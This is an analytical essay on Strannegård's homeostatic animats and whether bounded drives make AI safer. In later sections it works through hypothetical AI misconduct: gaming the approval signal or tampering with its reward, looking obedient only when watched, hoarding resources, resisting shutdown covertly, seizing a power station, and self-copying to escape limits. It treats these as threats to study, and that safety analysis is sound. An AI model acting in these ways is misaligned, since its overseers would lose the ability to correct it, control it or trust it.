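# Claes Strannegård on homeostatic drives and what they imply for AI goals and safety

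## What Strannegård has said about AI goals and safety

Claes Strannegård is a professor of cognitive science at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. He builds artificial animals, which are simulated creatures whose only goal is to keep needs such as energy and water satisfied. He proposes them as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of problems instead of one. This goal is unusual for an AI because it has a limit. An animal stops drinking when it has had enough, whereas a program that plays for points can always use more. Some writers on AI safety hope that an AI with such needs would be less dangerous than one with an open-ended objective. There is little written record of whether Strannegård shares this hope.

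Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, the agent learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. The designer decides what earns reward, and much of the agent's behaviour depends on that decision.

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions steady. An animal shivers, for example, when its temperature drops below its set point, the level that suits it. Researchers apply the idea to artificial agents by giving them internal quantities, called homeostatic variables or needs, and basing reward on changes in them. In *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals*, Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues (2018) define the reward as the change in each need from one moment to the next. Drinking brings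 reward while the animal is thirsty, but none once its water level is at the maximum. Such a drive is satiable, meaning it stops giving reward when the need is met and resumes when the need returns.

Decision theorists describe goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. If the number keeps growing with the amount of something, such as money or computing power, an agent that maximises utility always has a reason to get more. With a satiable drive, the number stops growing once the need is met. A program that always takes the action with the highest score is still a maximiser even when the score stops at 1, and it will choose a 99 per cent chance of a full stomach over a 98 per cent chance. A satisficer, which accepts any outcome above a threshold, would accept either. Strannegård's artificial animals take the highest-scoring action, apart from some random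 exploration, so they are maximisers with bounded needs.

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system behave as people want. Strannegård takes the problem from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### From logic to artificial animals

Strannegård's early work was in mathematical logic. The earliest publication on the University of Gothenburg's *Claes Strannegård* page is a 1999 article on interpretability over Peano arithmetic, where "interpretability" means a relation between formal theories, not the ability to look inside neural networks. He went on to study how people reason with limited mental resources, and wrote programs that continue number sequences and solve the visual puzzles in IQ tests. His interest in systems whose contents people can read predates his writing on alignment. He published a paper titled *Transparent Neural Networks* in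 2012, and later based the memory of his artificial animals on networks of that type.

The artificial animals are called animats. S. W. Wilson defined the term in 1986, and in 1991 he proposed the "animat path to AI", which aims to reach artificial intelligence by modelling animal behaviour. Strannegård follows that path. He argues that human intelligence is a special case of animal intelligence, since humans are animals, and that researchers can refine a single generic animal model step by step so that it survives in ever larger and more complex ecosystems. Strannegård and colleagues contrast this with research programmes that start from IQ tests, theorem proving, language comprehension or board games. Strannegård had worked on IQ tests and theorem proving.

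Wilson's animat lives in a sea of sensory signals and acts to roughly optimise how often a few special ones occur, such as those that accompany eating. His definition sets no point at which it should stop. *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Xu and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless credits Wilson with a model of homeostasis, the idea Strannegård took from the tradition. In Strannegård's *Generic animats* (2017), the goal is always to keep the animat's needs as satisfied as possible for as long as possible.

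His published reasons for taking this approach concern adaptability. The Swedish foundation Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse granted the project 414,000 kronor in 2017. According to the grant's summary, no household robot could do the dishes or the laundry, because AI programs had fixed architectures that engineers trained once for a single task. Animals adapt, so the project would imitate the way their nervous systems keep changing. The foundation gave another 256,000 kronor in 2018 for much the same reasons. Neither summary mentions safety.

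### The passage on alignment

Strannegård's explicit published discussion of alignment is section 8.2 of the 2018 paper, which takes up fewer than 300 words of the paper's 28 pages. It comes directly after a section on training animats the way people train dogs, with humans giving praise and blame through a need that they control.

Strannegård and colleagues call alignment "intrinsically hard" in the real world because nobody can predict which situations will arise, so nobody can be sure that a reward function is right for all of them. An autonomous agent's utility function is also difficult to change once the agent is in operation, so a mistake discovered late may be permanent. They write that simulation combined with human reward and punishment "might contribute strongly to alignment", but that, as with dogs, there is no guarantee. The comparison is a good one, because a guard dog's training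 shows how it behaves in the situations its trainer set up, but not how it will behave in others.

Strannegård and colleagues describe autonomous agents as safety-critical, whether they exist in software or in a body. Ideally, one would prove that an agent always, or never, takes certain actions in certain situations. Testing cannot replace proof, because in practice no one can test all the relevant cases. The researchers infer that neural networks alone were not suitable "at this stage" for controlling autonomous agents, because the networks were opaque and there seemed to be no efficient methods "at present" for formalising and proving their safety properties. Logic-based systems have a long tradition of formal verification, though they do not learn as well. The animat learns and stores what it learns in logical form, so its designers think it is suited to theorem proving.

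An earlier example in the paper clarifies what "transparent" means here. A bear eats blueberries and feels better, so its memory gains a node for "berry" and the belief that eating berries brings reward. Later it eats poisonous red honeysuckle berries and vomits. Its memory gains a second node, "berry AND red", with the belief that eating these brings punishment. When winter approaches, the hungry bear risks eating some shiny red cranberries and finds them delicious, and a third node records that berries both red and shiny are worth eating. An engineer could read such a memory and see what the animal has learned and exactly what each new node adds.

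Section 8.2 ends by suggesting a way to exploit this, which is to forbid the animat from changing the structure of its memory (the graph of nodes and connections) until there is a proof. Strannegård and colleagues do not specify what the proof should establish, but presumably it would show that the altered agent still avoids some list of forbidden actions.

As a sketch this is sensible, but the rule would govern only part of what the animat learns. Besides adding and removing nodes, the animat keeps numerical estimates of how much each action helps each need in a given situation. It revises these estimates from experience and uses them to choose its actions. A rule about the graph doesn't restrict the estimates, so the animat could come to prefer a different action without a structural change, and hence without a proof. It also explores by firing a random set of motors with some probability.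 Proving that the animat never does a certain thing would require constraining the estimates and the exploration as well. Waiting for a proof could also be dangerous. In the paper's simulations, an animat that could add nodes sometimes survived where one without that ability died, so an agent that needs a proof before it can learn that a swamp is poisonous may die first. None of the paper's eight experiments tested the proof requirement.

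Section 8.2 contains no argument that satiable needs make an agent safer. Its reasoning would apply unchanged to a logic-based agent that maximised profit without limit, and it would count against a perfectly homeostatic agent controlled by a neural network. The paper's introduction does mention that a given animal can take in only so much energy and water. This is presented as a fact about animals, in a passage on why a designer might keep the rewards for different needs separate instead of merging them, since no quantity of water makes up for a lack of energy. Strannegård and his co-authors do not claim that these limits are a safety property, though a reader who knows the alignment literature may see one there.

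### What became of the argument

The 2020 paper sets out a fuller version of the model, with reproduction and evolution, but does not discuss ethics, alignment or safety. Strannegård and colleagues make the ceiling on needs explicit. Each need runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is "a firm upper limit", the state of an animal that is full or no longer thirsty. They draw no conclusion from this about dangerous AI. They come closest to recommending homeostatic goals when they remark that an agent which only keeps its needs satisfied may, as a side effect, do well at survival, reproduction, parenting and cooperation. They measure all of these by biological fitness and do not consider what people want from the agent.

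The 2020 paper requires the system to be fully autonomous, and human engineers may not reprogram it, tweak it or inject knowledge after deployment. This fits awkwardly with section 8.2, which two years earlier had given the difficulty of changing a running agent's utility function as one of two reasons why alignment is hard. The ban is understandable, because an agent that engineers keep patching has not shown that it can adapt by itself, and people would still be allowed to train the animat with rewards. But the ban removes the most obvious remedy for a badly chosen goal, and Strannegård and colleagues do not discuss what should replace it. The paper does still contain material for proofs, since they note that the animat's patterns and actions translate into simple sentences of modal logic, a logic that can express what happens at the next moment.

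Most of that material is gone from *The Ecosystem Path to AGI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents Ecotwin, an open-source ecosystem simulator in which each animal has three separate networks. A happiness network turns sensor readings into a single value whose changes serve as the reward, a reflex network holds hard-wired responses, and a policy network selects actions. The policy network is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts connection weights in small steps. What a simulated deer has learned about wolves is stored in those weights, so an engineer can't read it from nodes with labels like "berry AND red" or require a proof each time a node is added.

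The policy network is the kind of controller that section 8.2 considered unsuitable on its own for an autonomous agent. A simulated deer does not need a safety proof, and Ecotwin's first task was to reproduce patterns that ecologists see in nature. But Strannegård and colleagues suggest that simulators of this kind might serve as "general AI gyms", where populations evolve together without human intervention and selection favours the more intelligent. If that worked, the 2018 concern would fully apply, and the 2021 paper does not address it.

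The reflex network might save a little of the earlier argument. It is fixed during an animal's life, and designers often write it by hand. For each action it outputs −1, 0 or 1, to block, accept or force it. The policy network marks its chosen action with a 1, the simulator adds the two numbers, and the animal performs only those actions whose sum is above zero. A block therefore cancels the policy network's choice (−1 + 1 = 0), however opaque that network is. So one can prove that a given animal never performs a certain action when its sensors give a certain reading, which is the kind of statement required in section 8.2. But the guarantee covers only sensor readings, not the situations behind them, and mutation may alter the next generation's reflexes. Strannegård and colleagues include reflexes because an animal cannot learn by trial and error to avoid food that kills it at the first bite.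 They do not present reflexes as a safeguard for people.

The 2018 judgement that there were "no efficient methods" for verifying neural networks is also out of date as a description of the field in 2026. Researchers have since built tools that prove limited properties of trained networks, for instance that small changes to an input leave the output the same. If such tools came to cover networks that control autonomous agents, Strannegård's reason for preferring logic would no longer apply, though his demand for proof would remain.

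His later public remarks do not develop the subject further. In a 2023 University of Gothenburg interview about his promotion, *New professor is creating AI that imitates animal cognition*, he says his personal goal is a program that can match a fruit fly at adapting and surviving in environments it has not seen before. He expects the animal models to benefit society by improving environmental decisions. People could build a digital twin of a real ecosystem, fell the forest or ban fishing in the model, and observe what happens to the populations. He also admits to "a certain concern" about being taken for an expert who can comment on all sorts of things, including the future with AI. That concern may partly explain why he has said so little publicly about AI goals and safety.

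At the time, he was helping to organise AGI-23, the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Stockholm in June 2023. AAAI's announcement, *The 16th Annual AGI Conference (AGI-23)*, lists his e-mail address as the contact and includes an idea also found in his papers, that human intelligence evolved mainly for everyday problems of survival. In the University of Gothenburg interview, he hopes the conference will give plenty of space to ethical issues and the debate about large language models, but he does not connect those issues with his own agents.

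Searches in English and Swedish found no talk, interview or article in which Strannegård argues that bounded drives would make an AI safer, though they could have missed a spoken remark. Others do argue this. In *Why Modelling Multi-Objective Homeostasis Is Essential for AI Alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas contrasts homeostatic goals with the utility maximisers usually discussed in AI safety, and notes that the idea had received very little discussion until then.

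## How his agents' drives work, and what is bounded in them

Pihlakas contrasts homeostatic goals with utility maximisation, but Strannegård's animats combine the two. Following the model from the needs to the choice of an action helps show which of their quantities are bounded.

### From needs to actions

In the 2018 paper, Strannegård and colleagues give each animat a set of needs. Each need has a level between 0 and 1, which the animat reads at every tick of a simulated clock. The animat's vitality is the level of its least satisfied need, so an animat with water at 0.8 and energy at 0.6 has a vitality of 0.6. An animat dies when its vitality reaches 0. Strannegård and colleagues designed the learning and decision rules with long-term vitality as the only goal.

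Reward is the change in a need's level, so a meal that raises energy from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers water slightly brings an energy reward of 0.1 and a small water punishment. The animat learns from these changes to estimate how much each action helps each need, both immediately and later. These estimates are called Q-values. When several nodes in its memory fit the situation, the animat averages their estimates, giving more weight to those that have fluctuated less.

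To choose an action, the animat takes the present level of each need and adds the change it expects, multiplied by a constant λ (lambda) that sets how much the future counts relative to the present. The lowest of the resulting numbers is the action's score:

score(action) = minimum over all needs i of (x_i + λ × expected change in x_i)

The animat then performs the action with the highest score, except when it explores at random.

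The paper's simplest experiment supplies numbers for an example. A sheep lives in a world with one block of grass, one of sand and one of water. Eating grass adds 0.1 to its energy and takes 0.001 from its water, and drinking does the reverse. Suppose that the sheep has energy 0.6 and water 0.8, that λ is 1, and that its estimates equal these immediate effects. Suppose also that it can eat and drink from where it stands. (In the experiment it has to walk between the blocks.) The two actions then compare as follows:

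| Action | Energy afterwards | Water afterwards | Lowest need (the score) | Sum of needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.700 | 0.799 | 0.700 | 1.499 |
| Drink | 0.599 | 0.900 | 0.599 | 1.499 |

The sheep eats. If its needs were added together, eating and drinking would score equally, because plenty of water would make up for hunger. After a second meal the sheep has energy 0.8 and water 0.798, and it switches to drinking.

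The minimum also makes the animat cautious. Strannegård and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that an action excellent for one need but disastrous for another counts as disastrous, which is right for an animal that dies as soon as any need reaches 0.

The 2020 paper also tries to make exploration depend on how well the animat is doing. A lamprey feeding on a host fish should not let go just to try something new, but it should let go if the host dies. The researchers add an exploration bonus to each action's value for each need. The bonus is a random number minus the need's recent change, so it is larger when the need has been falling.

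The formula doesn't achieve this. The recent change is the same for every action, so in an animat with one need it raises or lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. With several needs it can be harmful, because the bonus makes a falling need look better satisfied than it is, and the animat may attend to another need instead. The basic rule doesn't have this flaw, which comes from one proposed refinement.

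### Three versions of the drive

In the 2018 and 2020 models, a full animal neither benefits from another meal nor is harmed by it. The ceiling limits the variable inside the animal, not the supply of food. According to the 2020 paper, a full animal might still store energy outside its body, or inside it as fat.

The 2020 paper uses a pair of needs for quantities that can be too high as well as too low. It represents body temperature as "cool" and "warmth". Both are 1 when the temperature is ideal, and one of them drops when the animal is too hot or too cold. The paper represents pain as a need called integrity, which is 1 when nothing hurts.

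*Exploration Strategies for Homeostatic Agents* (Andersson, Strandman and Strannegård, 2019) uses optimal levels instead. Its agents try to keep internal variables as close to the optimum as possible, and they receive reward for moving towards it and punishment for moving away. The agents can also consider which levels are acceptable when deciding when to explore, but this doesn't change their objective.

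One formula for such a drive comes from the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, and *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) explains and builds on it. In its simplest form, for a single need, the drive is the distance between the present level and the set point, and the reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks. If the set point for energy is 0.7, a meal that takes the animal from 0.6 to 0.7 earns a reward of 0.1, and an identical second meal, which takes it to 0.8, earns −0.1.

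If the set point is 1, the top of the scale, the formula gives exactly the reward of the 2018 model. The capped need is therefore a special case in which the animal cannot overshoot. When an agent can easily get more than it needs, a cap only removes its reason to continue, while a set point inside the range also gives it a reason to stop.

The 2021 Ecotwin model departs further from both. Instead of several needs, it uses a single value, the output of its happiness network, which may depend on anything the animal senses. A deer's happiness depends on its energy and the smell of wolves, a wolf's on its energy and the smell of deer, and that of a copepod, a tiny crustacean, on its energy and light.

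The general definition sets no upper limit on happiness and does not require the inputs to be bodily needs. A happiness network that counted the deer in sight would meet the definition, and an agent with that network would always be happier with more deer.

Strannegård supervised the thesis behind the deer and wolf study, Karlsson's *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2021). It computes the main part of a simulated animal's happiness as ln(1 + 10E) / ln(11), where E is the animal's energy between 0 and 1. This value also runs from 0 to 1, but it rises fastest when energy is low. Raising energy from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.17 to happiness, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.04, so the same mouthful of grass adds about four times as much happiness for a starving deer as for a well-fed one.

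Each smell contributes at most 0.01. The smell of food counts for less as the animal fills up, but the smell of a wolf is equally unpleasant to a hungry deer and a full one. This part of the drive is bounded, but eating doesn't satisfy it, and it fades only when the wolf is farther away.

Using a single value also removes the protection that the minimum provided. Unless the designer builds the happiness network carefully, a pleasant smell can make up for a lack of water. Kleve and Ferrari (2022), part of the same research project, address this in *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They construct happiness from a separate utility function for each need and give vital needs priority over the others.

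### What is bounded

The following calculation is not in Strannegård's papers, although it uses only their definitions. Let h_t be an agent's happiness at time t. (In the models with separate needs, h_t can stand for the level of any one of them.) The reward at each step is the change in happiness, so the rewards from the start to time T add up to

(h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_T − h_(T−1)) = h_T − h_0

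All the values in between cancel, so if happiness stays between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 1, however long the agent lives and however much it eats. The agent also gains nothing by letting itself go hungry so that it can enjoy eating again, because it loses as much happiness by going hungry as it regains by eating.

Reinforcement learning agents usually discount the future. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for every step they have to wait for it. For an agent that goes on without end, the discounted total is

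−h_0 + (1 − γ) × (h_1 + γh_2 + γ²h_3 + …)

This follows because each h_t after h_0 appears twice, with weight γ^(t−1) as the end of one step and −γ^t as the start of the next, which leaves (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). These weights add up to 1, so the total is −h_0 plus a weighted average of future happiness, in which the near future counts most. If happiness stays between 0 and 1, the total lies between −h_0 and 1 − h_0.

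If an agent starts at 0.6 with γ = 0.9, fills up in one step and stays full forever, its total is 0.4. If it settles at 0.8 instead, the total is 0.2. If it fills up, stays full for ten steps and then dies, with happiness 0 from then on, the total is about 0.05. The total has a limit, but the agent still gets a higher total by being fuller and by staying full indefinitely.

Keramati and Gutkin had already proved a closely related result for set points. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the two showed that maximising the discounted sum of rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of drives.

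The bound depends on the happiness function. If happiness has no ceiling, as the 2021 definition allows, the calculation gives no limit on the total. Extra rewards also change the total. Karlsson subtracts 5 when an animal dies, but happiness in his formula has a range of only about 1, so before discounting, avoiding death is worth more to his deer than any improvement in its condition.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, a more recent thesis supervised by Strannegård, Palak (2026) rewards sheep and wolves for their current levels of energy and water instead of for changes in those levels. The animals receive a separate reward for each need at every step. Each reward rises along a curve and levels off at 1 when the energy or water level reaches 0.8. A level of 0.4 already earns 0.75, so most of the reward comes from the first half of that range.

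An animal with both needs above 0.8 collects 2 points per step, and without discounting its total grows for as long as it lives. Discounting removes most of the difference between this reward and one whose total can never exceed 1. By the formula above, rewarding changes in happiness is the same as rewarding its level, apart from a constant factor and a starting value that the agent cannot alter. If happiness falls to 0 at death, both kinds of reward rank all courses of action in the same order.

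Of these models, Palak's comes closest to a satisficer, because of its flat stretch above 0.8. His sheep gains nothing immediately by raising its water from 0.85 to 0.95. But the extra water can still raise its expected total, because the sheep will need to drink again later, and the learning algorithm still searches for the highest total it can find.

The 2018 sheep shows more plainly that the bound does not turn these agents into satisficers. It keeps eating and drinking until both needs are close to 1, rather than stopping at a comfortable 0.8.

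The agents' satiety is also temporary. In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, an agent's internal state stays fixed when the agent does nothing, so it can reach its set point once and then rest forever. Laurencon and colleagues consider this a flaw in a model of living things, and they add a body whose state drifts even when the agent does nothing.

Strannegård's animals have a metabolism too. In *Efficient Concept Formation in Large State Spaces* (Mäkeläinen, Torén and Strannegård, 2018), a simulated cat loses 0.02 of its energy at every tick and another 0.01 whenever it moves. A safe fish restores 0.3, enough for about ten steps. Karlsson's deer can stand still for 2,500 time steps on a full store of energy but can run at top speed for only slightly more than 300. The sheep in the example cannot rest, since each of its four actions lowers at least one need. A ceiling on an agent's needs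 will not make it finish its work and stop if the needs keep coming back.

### A need for approval

The drives described so far serve the animat itself. In the 2018 paper, Strannegård and colleagues also consider how people could put an animat to use. A trainer can reward it through a need it already has, for instance by giving it energy, but this has no effect once its energy is at 1. Alternatively, the animat can have a separate need that people control with praise and blame. The designer can give this need priority by rescaling the others.

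The paper gives no numbers for this, but suppose an animat has energy 0.2 and approval 0.4. Energy is lower, so the animat looks for food. If the designer replaces each energy level x with 0.5 + 0.5x when the animat compares its needs, its energy of 0.2 counts as 0.6. Approval is now lower, so the animat seeks approval first, even though it is nearly starved.

This rescaling never counts energy as less than 0.5, so an animat whose approval stays below that level may starve while working for praise. A gentler formula, 0.2 + 0.8x, would turn an energy of 0.2 into 0.36, and the animat would eat first. With either formula, the rule for death has to use the original energy level, because the rescaled one never reaches 0.

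In the 2018 model an animat dies when any need reaches 0, so enough blame would kill it unless the new need were exempt from that rule. The 2020 paper suggests letting needs that are not vital vary only between some positive number and 1, so that they never reach 0.

A more serious difficulty is that the reward depends on the level of approval, regardless of how the animat raises it. The trainer praises a guard animal because it seems to have guarded the sheep. An animal that learns to look alert only when the trainer is watching gets the same praise for less effort. If it can reach the device that registers praise, it could raise the level without pleasing anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering when the agent interferes with the reward mechanism itself.

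The ceiling helps a little, since an animat with full approval gains nothing from more praise. But Strannegård and colleagues do not specify whether approval fades. If it does not, a fully approved animat has no reason to obey except to avoid blame. If it does, the animat has a new incentive to get praise, fairly or unfairly, each time it fades. Rescaling makes this worse, because an animat that puts approval before food will also go hungry to get praise it has not earned.

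### Reflexes as a veto

Designers can also restrict what an agent does without changing what it finds rewarding. In the 2018 and 2020 models, a reflex can trigger an action but cannot directly forbid one, although the 2020 paper mentions that opposing muscles may fire together, as in a cramp, and produce no movement. Ecotwin's reflex network can also forbid an action, using the value −1.

Strannegård and colleagues illustrate this with a newborn lamb, which has one reflex for sucking and another that stops it from inhaling liquid. Suppose each network's output lists the lamb's possible actions in the order suck, inhale, walk. Under water, the reflex network outputs (0, −1, 0). If the policy network selects inhaling, it outputs (0, 1, 0), the two outputs sum to (0, 0, 0), and the lamb does nothing at that moment. The simulator does not replace the blocked action with the policy network's next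 best action.

The agent performs a forced action in addition to the chosen one. If the reflex network outputs (1, 0, 0) while the policy network selects walking, the lamb sucks and walks at the same time.

Unlike the need for approval, a veto does not compete with hunger, so a starving agent cannot override it unless the designer has made the reflex depend on the energy sensor. But the veto does not change the happiness network. If a reflex stops a robot from grabbing a certain object and the robot can get the same reward by pushing the object off the table, the learning algorithm will favour pushing. The designer therefore has to block every action that leads to the unwanted result.

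## Whether bounded goals would make an AI safer

Blocking every harmful action would be much harder with a highly capable agent, and many writers on AI safety fear that such an agent would treat people as obstacles to its goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a capable AI reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. An AI that forecasts the weather and one that makes paperclips can both do more with extra computers, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. This is known as instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same intermediate, or instrumental, ones.

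A bounded goal seems to weaken the argument that an AI would seek power, since an agent with enough resources to meet its goal has no use for more. How much it does so depends on why the agent would seek power. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes discusses AGI that would learn as the human brain does. He traces instrumental convergence to preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because resources gathered now then have time to become useful. An agent without such preferences would have little reason to build up power. But Byrnes thinks it would also achieve little, and that a company with a less cautious design would outcompete its makers.

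A bounded goal can meet this condition, because staying full forever is a goal about the distant future. Strannegård's animats try to keep their needs satisfied for as long as possible, so a sufficiently intelligent one would have the kind of preference Byrnes describes. Its needs have a ceiling, so more is not always better, but resources would still help it protect what it already has.

### The case for homeostatic goals

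Pihlakas argues that most biological goals have an optimal zone, and that overshooting it damages the goal itself. People need water to live, for example, but drinking far too much can kill them. A properly homeostatic agent would therefore avoid excess. Pihlakas considers this a stricter principle than "mild optimisation", where an agent merely refrains from trying too hard.

He also wants agents to have several needs that must all be met together. One way to achieve this is to penalise each need by the square of its distance from its set point and add up the penalties. A single need that is 4 units off gives a penalty of 16, while two needs that are each 2 units off give a total of 8. The agent therefore does better by keeping all its needs roughly met than by meeting one perfectly and neglecting another.

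Once all the needs are close to their targets, the agent can rest. An AI asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and stop looking for improvements. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept interruption more easily than a simple maximiser, which often resists shutdown as a threat to its only goal.

Strannegård's animats fit the part about several needs well. Their decision rule depends only on the lowest need, so it allows even less neglect of any one need than a sum of squares would. The part about excess fits less well. A full sheep in the 2018 experiment stops eating only because each mouthful slightly lowers its water level. If eating didn't use up water, the sheep would be indifferent between standing still and eating the rest of the field.

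The animats in *Exploration Strategies for Homeostatic Agents* are closer to what Pihlakas wants, because their needs have optimal levels instead of caps. But an optimal level constrains only the variable it is set for. If that variable is the energy in the agent's body, the agent is penalized for overeating but not for storing too much food. Pihlakas acknowledges that agents may pursue open-ended instrumental goals, such as accumulating money. He proposes that instrumental goals should bring diminishing returns and that agents should have additional objectives for leaving their surroundings undisturbed. The animats have neither safeguard, so an optimal energy level would not keep them from collecting resources without limit.

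### Making sure of the next meal

A squirrel that has eaten enough still buries nuts, and an AI with a bounded goal might also keep working after it seems to have met that goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always raise the probability of success a little by checking again, and it may use more and more resources to do so.

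The 2020 paper by Strannegård and colleagues allows for external stores of energy, which would be a form of hoarding. An animat could in principle learn to build up these stores, because its estimates of an action's value include later effects.

A calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an animal is completely full while it lives, that its happiness is 0 after death, and that it survives each time step with probability s. With the discount factor γ from the previous section, the weighted average of its future happiness is (1 − γ)s / (1 − γs). A store of food raises s:

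| Discount factor γ | s = 0.99 | s = 0.999 | s = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (short-sighted) | 0.908 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | 0.497 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

Because the risk of death recurs at every step, raising the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.41 to the far-sighted animal's average. It adds only 0.08 to the short-sighted animal's. A designer might therefore prefer short-sighted agents, but in the 2020 model offspring inherit the discount factor with mutations. If hoarding helped animats survive and reproduce, evolution could make them more far-sighted even though their needs stayed the same.

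The table also contains the best argument for bounded goals. Raising s again, from 0.999 to 0.9999, adds only 0.08 for the far-sighted animal, and no store can lift the average above 1. If building a barn uses up something the agent needs, then at some point the agent does better not to build another.

The same limit makes a comfortable agent cautious. Suppose an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying satisfied if it cooperates with people. If it instead tries to seize a power station, it has a 90 per cent chance of being satisfied for good and a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. An agent with bounded needs should cooperate. An agent that valued electricity without limit might prefer the gamble if the power station supplied a thousand times as much as it had now. But if the bounded agent came to believe that people would probably switch it off, its chance of staying satisfied by cooperating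 might drop to 50 per cent, and it would do better to try to seize the power station. The safety from bounded needs therefore depends partly on how secure the agent is.

### Shutdown

Whether shutdown counts as death for an agent therefore matters a great deal. Strannegård and colleagues describe homeostatic agents as regulating their needs and thereby surviving as long as possible. If permanent shutdown counts as death, it takes an animat whose needs are fully met from the best state in the model to the worst. A capable planner with the goal of surviving would then have a reason to resist shutdown, even though nobody had programmed it to. It could do so covertly, and Byrnes expects a good enough planner to hide its intentions from programmers who would otherwise edit it.

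The existing animats could hardly learn to avoid shutdown from shutdown itself, because any reward or punishment arrives at the next tick, and after a sudden shutdown there is none. They could still learn from events that precede it. If a robot's keepers always unplugged its charger an hour before switching it off, its energy would fall during that hour, and it would learn to avoid situations in which they unplug the charger. Karlsson's penalty of 5 points for dying gives the learning algorithm a more direct signal. Evolution could produce the same behavior without any such signal, because animats that happened to run away from the off switch would leave more offspring.

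An animat can more easily be made to accept pauses than permanent shutdown. If the operators freeze a simulated animat together with its world, its needs are unchanged when they restart it, so it loses nothing. A robot's battery may run down while the robot is off, but the operators can recharge it before restarting the robot. They could also praise the animat after each pause, which would help satisfy the need for approval described earlier. They can't praise it after a permanent shutdown, so it might learn to accept pauses but still resist being switched off for good.

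The 2020 model contains something like a permanent shutdown that animats do not resist. Each animat dies at a maximum age, however well fed it is. The limit does not affect its decisions, which depend only on its needs and what it has learned about them. A more intelligent agent might notice that others of its kind die at a certain age, and would then have a reason to look for a way around the limit.

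Pihlakas's reply to such worries works for some agents. An AI that has made 100 paperclips need not guard them for ever, because its customer may soon take them away, which completes the task. But a need for energy never ends, so Pihlakas's argument about interruption is more convincing for an AI with limited tasks than for an artificial animal that has to keep itself alive.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

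Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that designing an agent to accept anything good enough might not make it safer. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is nine paperclips, it accepts a plan with a 90 per cent chance of producing ten.

A satisficer could try to reach its utility threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well on average, so it should reach the threshold if the satisficer has any strategy that does. For an AI that can edit its own program, rewriting itself this way may be easier than working out a complicated strategy in advance. The satisficer's goal neither favours this plan nor rules it out.

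A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect an average of only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises the average to 9 and meets her threshold.

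Another commenter objected that the limit belongs inside the utility function. An agent that scores 1 when it expects to have between 8 and 11 paperclips, and 0 otherwise, would have no reason to become a paperclip maximiser, because it would end up with too many. This answers one version of the argument well and shows why a penalty for excess matters. But such an agent already maximises a bounded utility function. Strannegård's animats do too, so they don't need to transform themselves into maximisers.

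An AI with bounded goals might still have a reason to delegate. A reader of Pihlakas's essay imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is too lazy to build a fortress around them. It could rent a server, copy its own program without the laziness, and leave the copy to guard the bin. Pihlakas replied that a proper agent would remain responsible for its copy and would consider, before launching it, whether the fortress would harm any of its other objectives. He added that homeostasis is only one of several necessary properties.

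His reply works only if the agent's objectives include whatever the copy might damage. An animat that needs energy and water would take harm to people into account only when the harm affected its own supply of either. The danger is remote at present because the animats have a fixed decision rule and cannot write programs, but it would become relevant if Strannegård's approach produced general intelligence.

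Having several needs does not avoid Armstrong's argument either. One commenter in the discussion pointed out that two thresholds N₁ and N₂ for the utilities U₁ and U₂ can be combined into one, since the agent only has to keep the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ above zero. The animat's minimum over its needs works in much the same way. Another commenter answered that each additional need makes it harder for an agent to ruin something people value, because the things people value are often connected. This seems plausible for an agent with hundreds of human concerns, but Strannegård's sheep has two needs, and neither involves people.

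### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit how hard an agent optimises without changing its goal. She developed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) includes her example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer would rank a range of ordinary plans, such as those human traders might make, by expected profit. It would then choose at random from, say, the top 10 per cent instead of taking the best plan. Suppose that one ordinary plan in 1,000 would crash the market, and that all such plans are profitable enough to rank in the top 10 per cent. The quantilizer then has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing one, whereas a maximiser would certainly choose one if it ranked first. The protection weakens with repetition, since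 over 100 independent choices the quantilizer would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one crash. It also depends on the ordinary plans being fairly safe.

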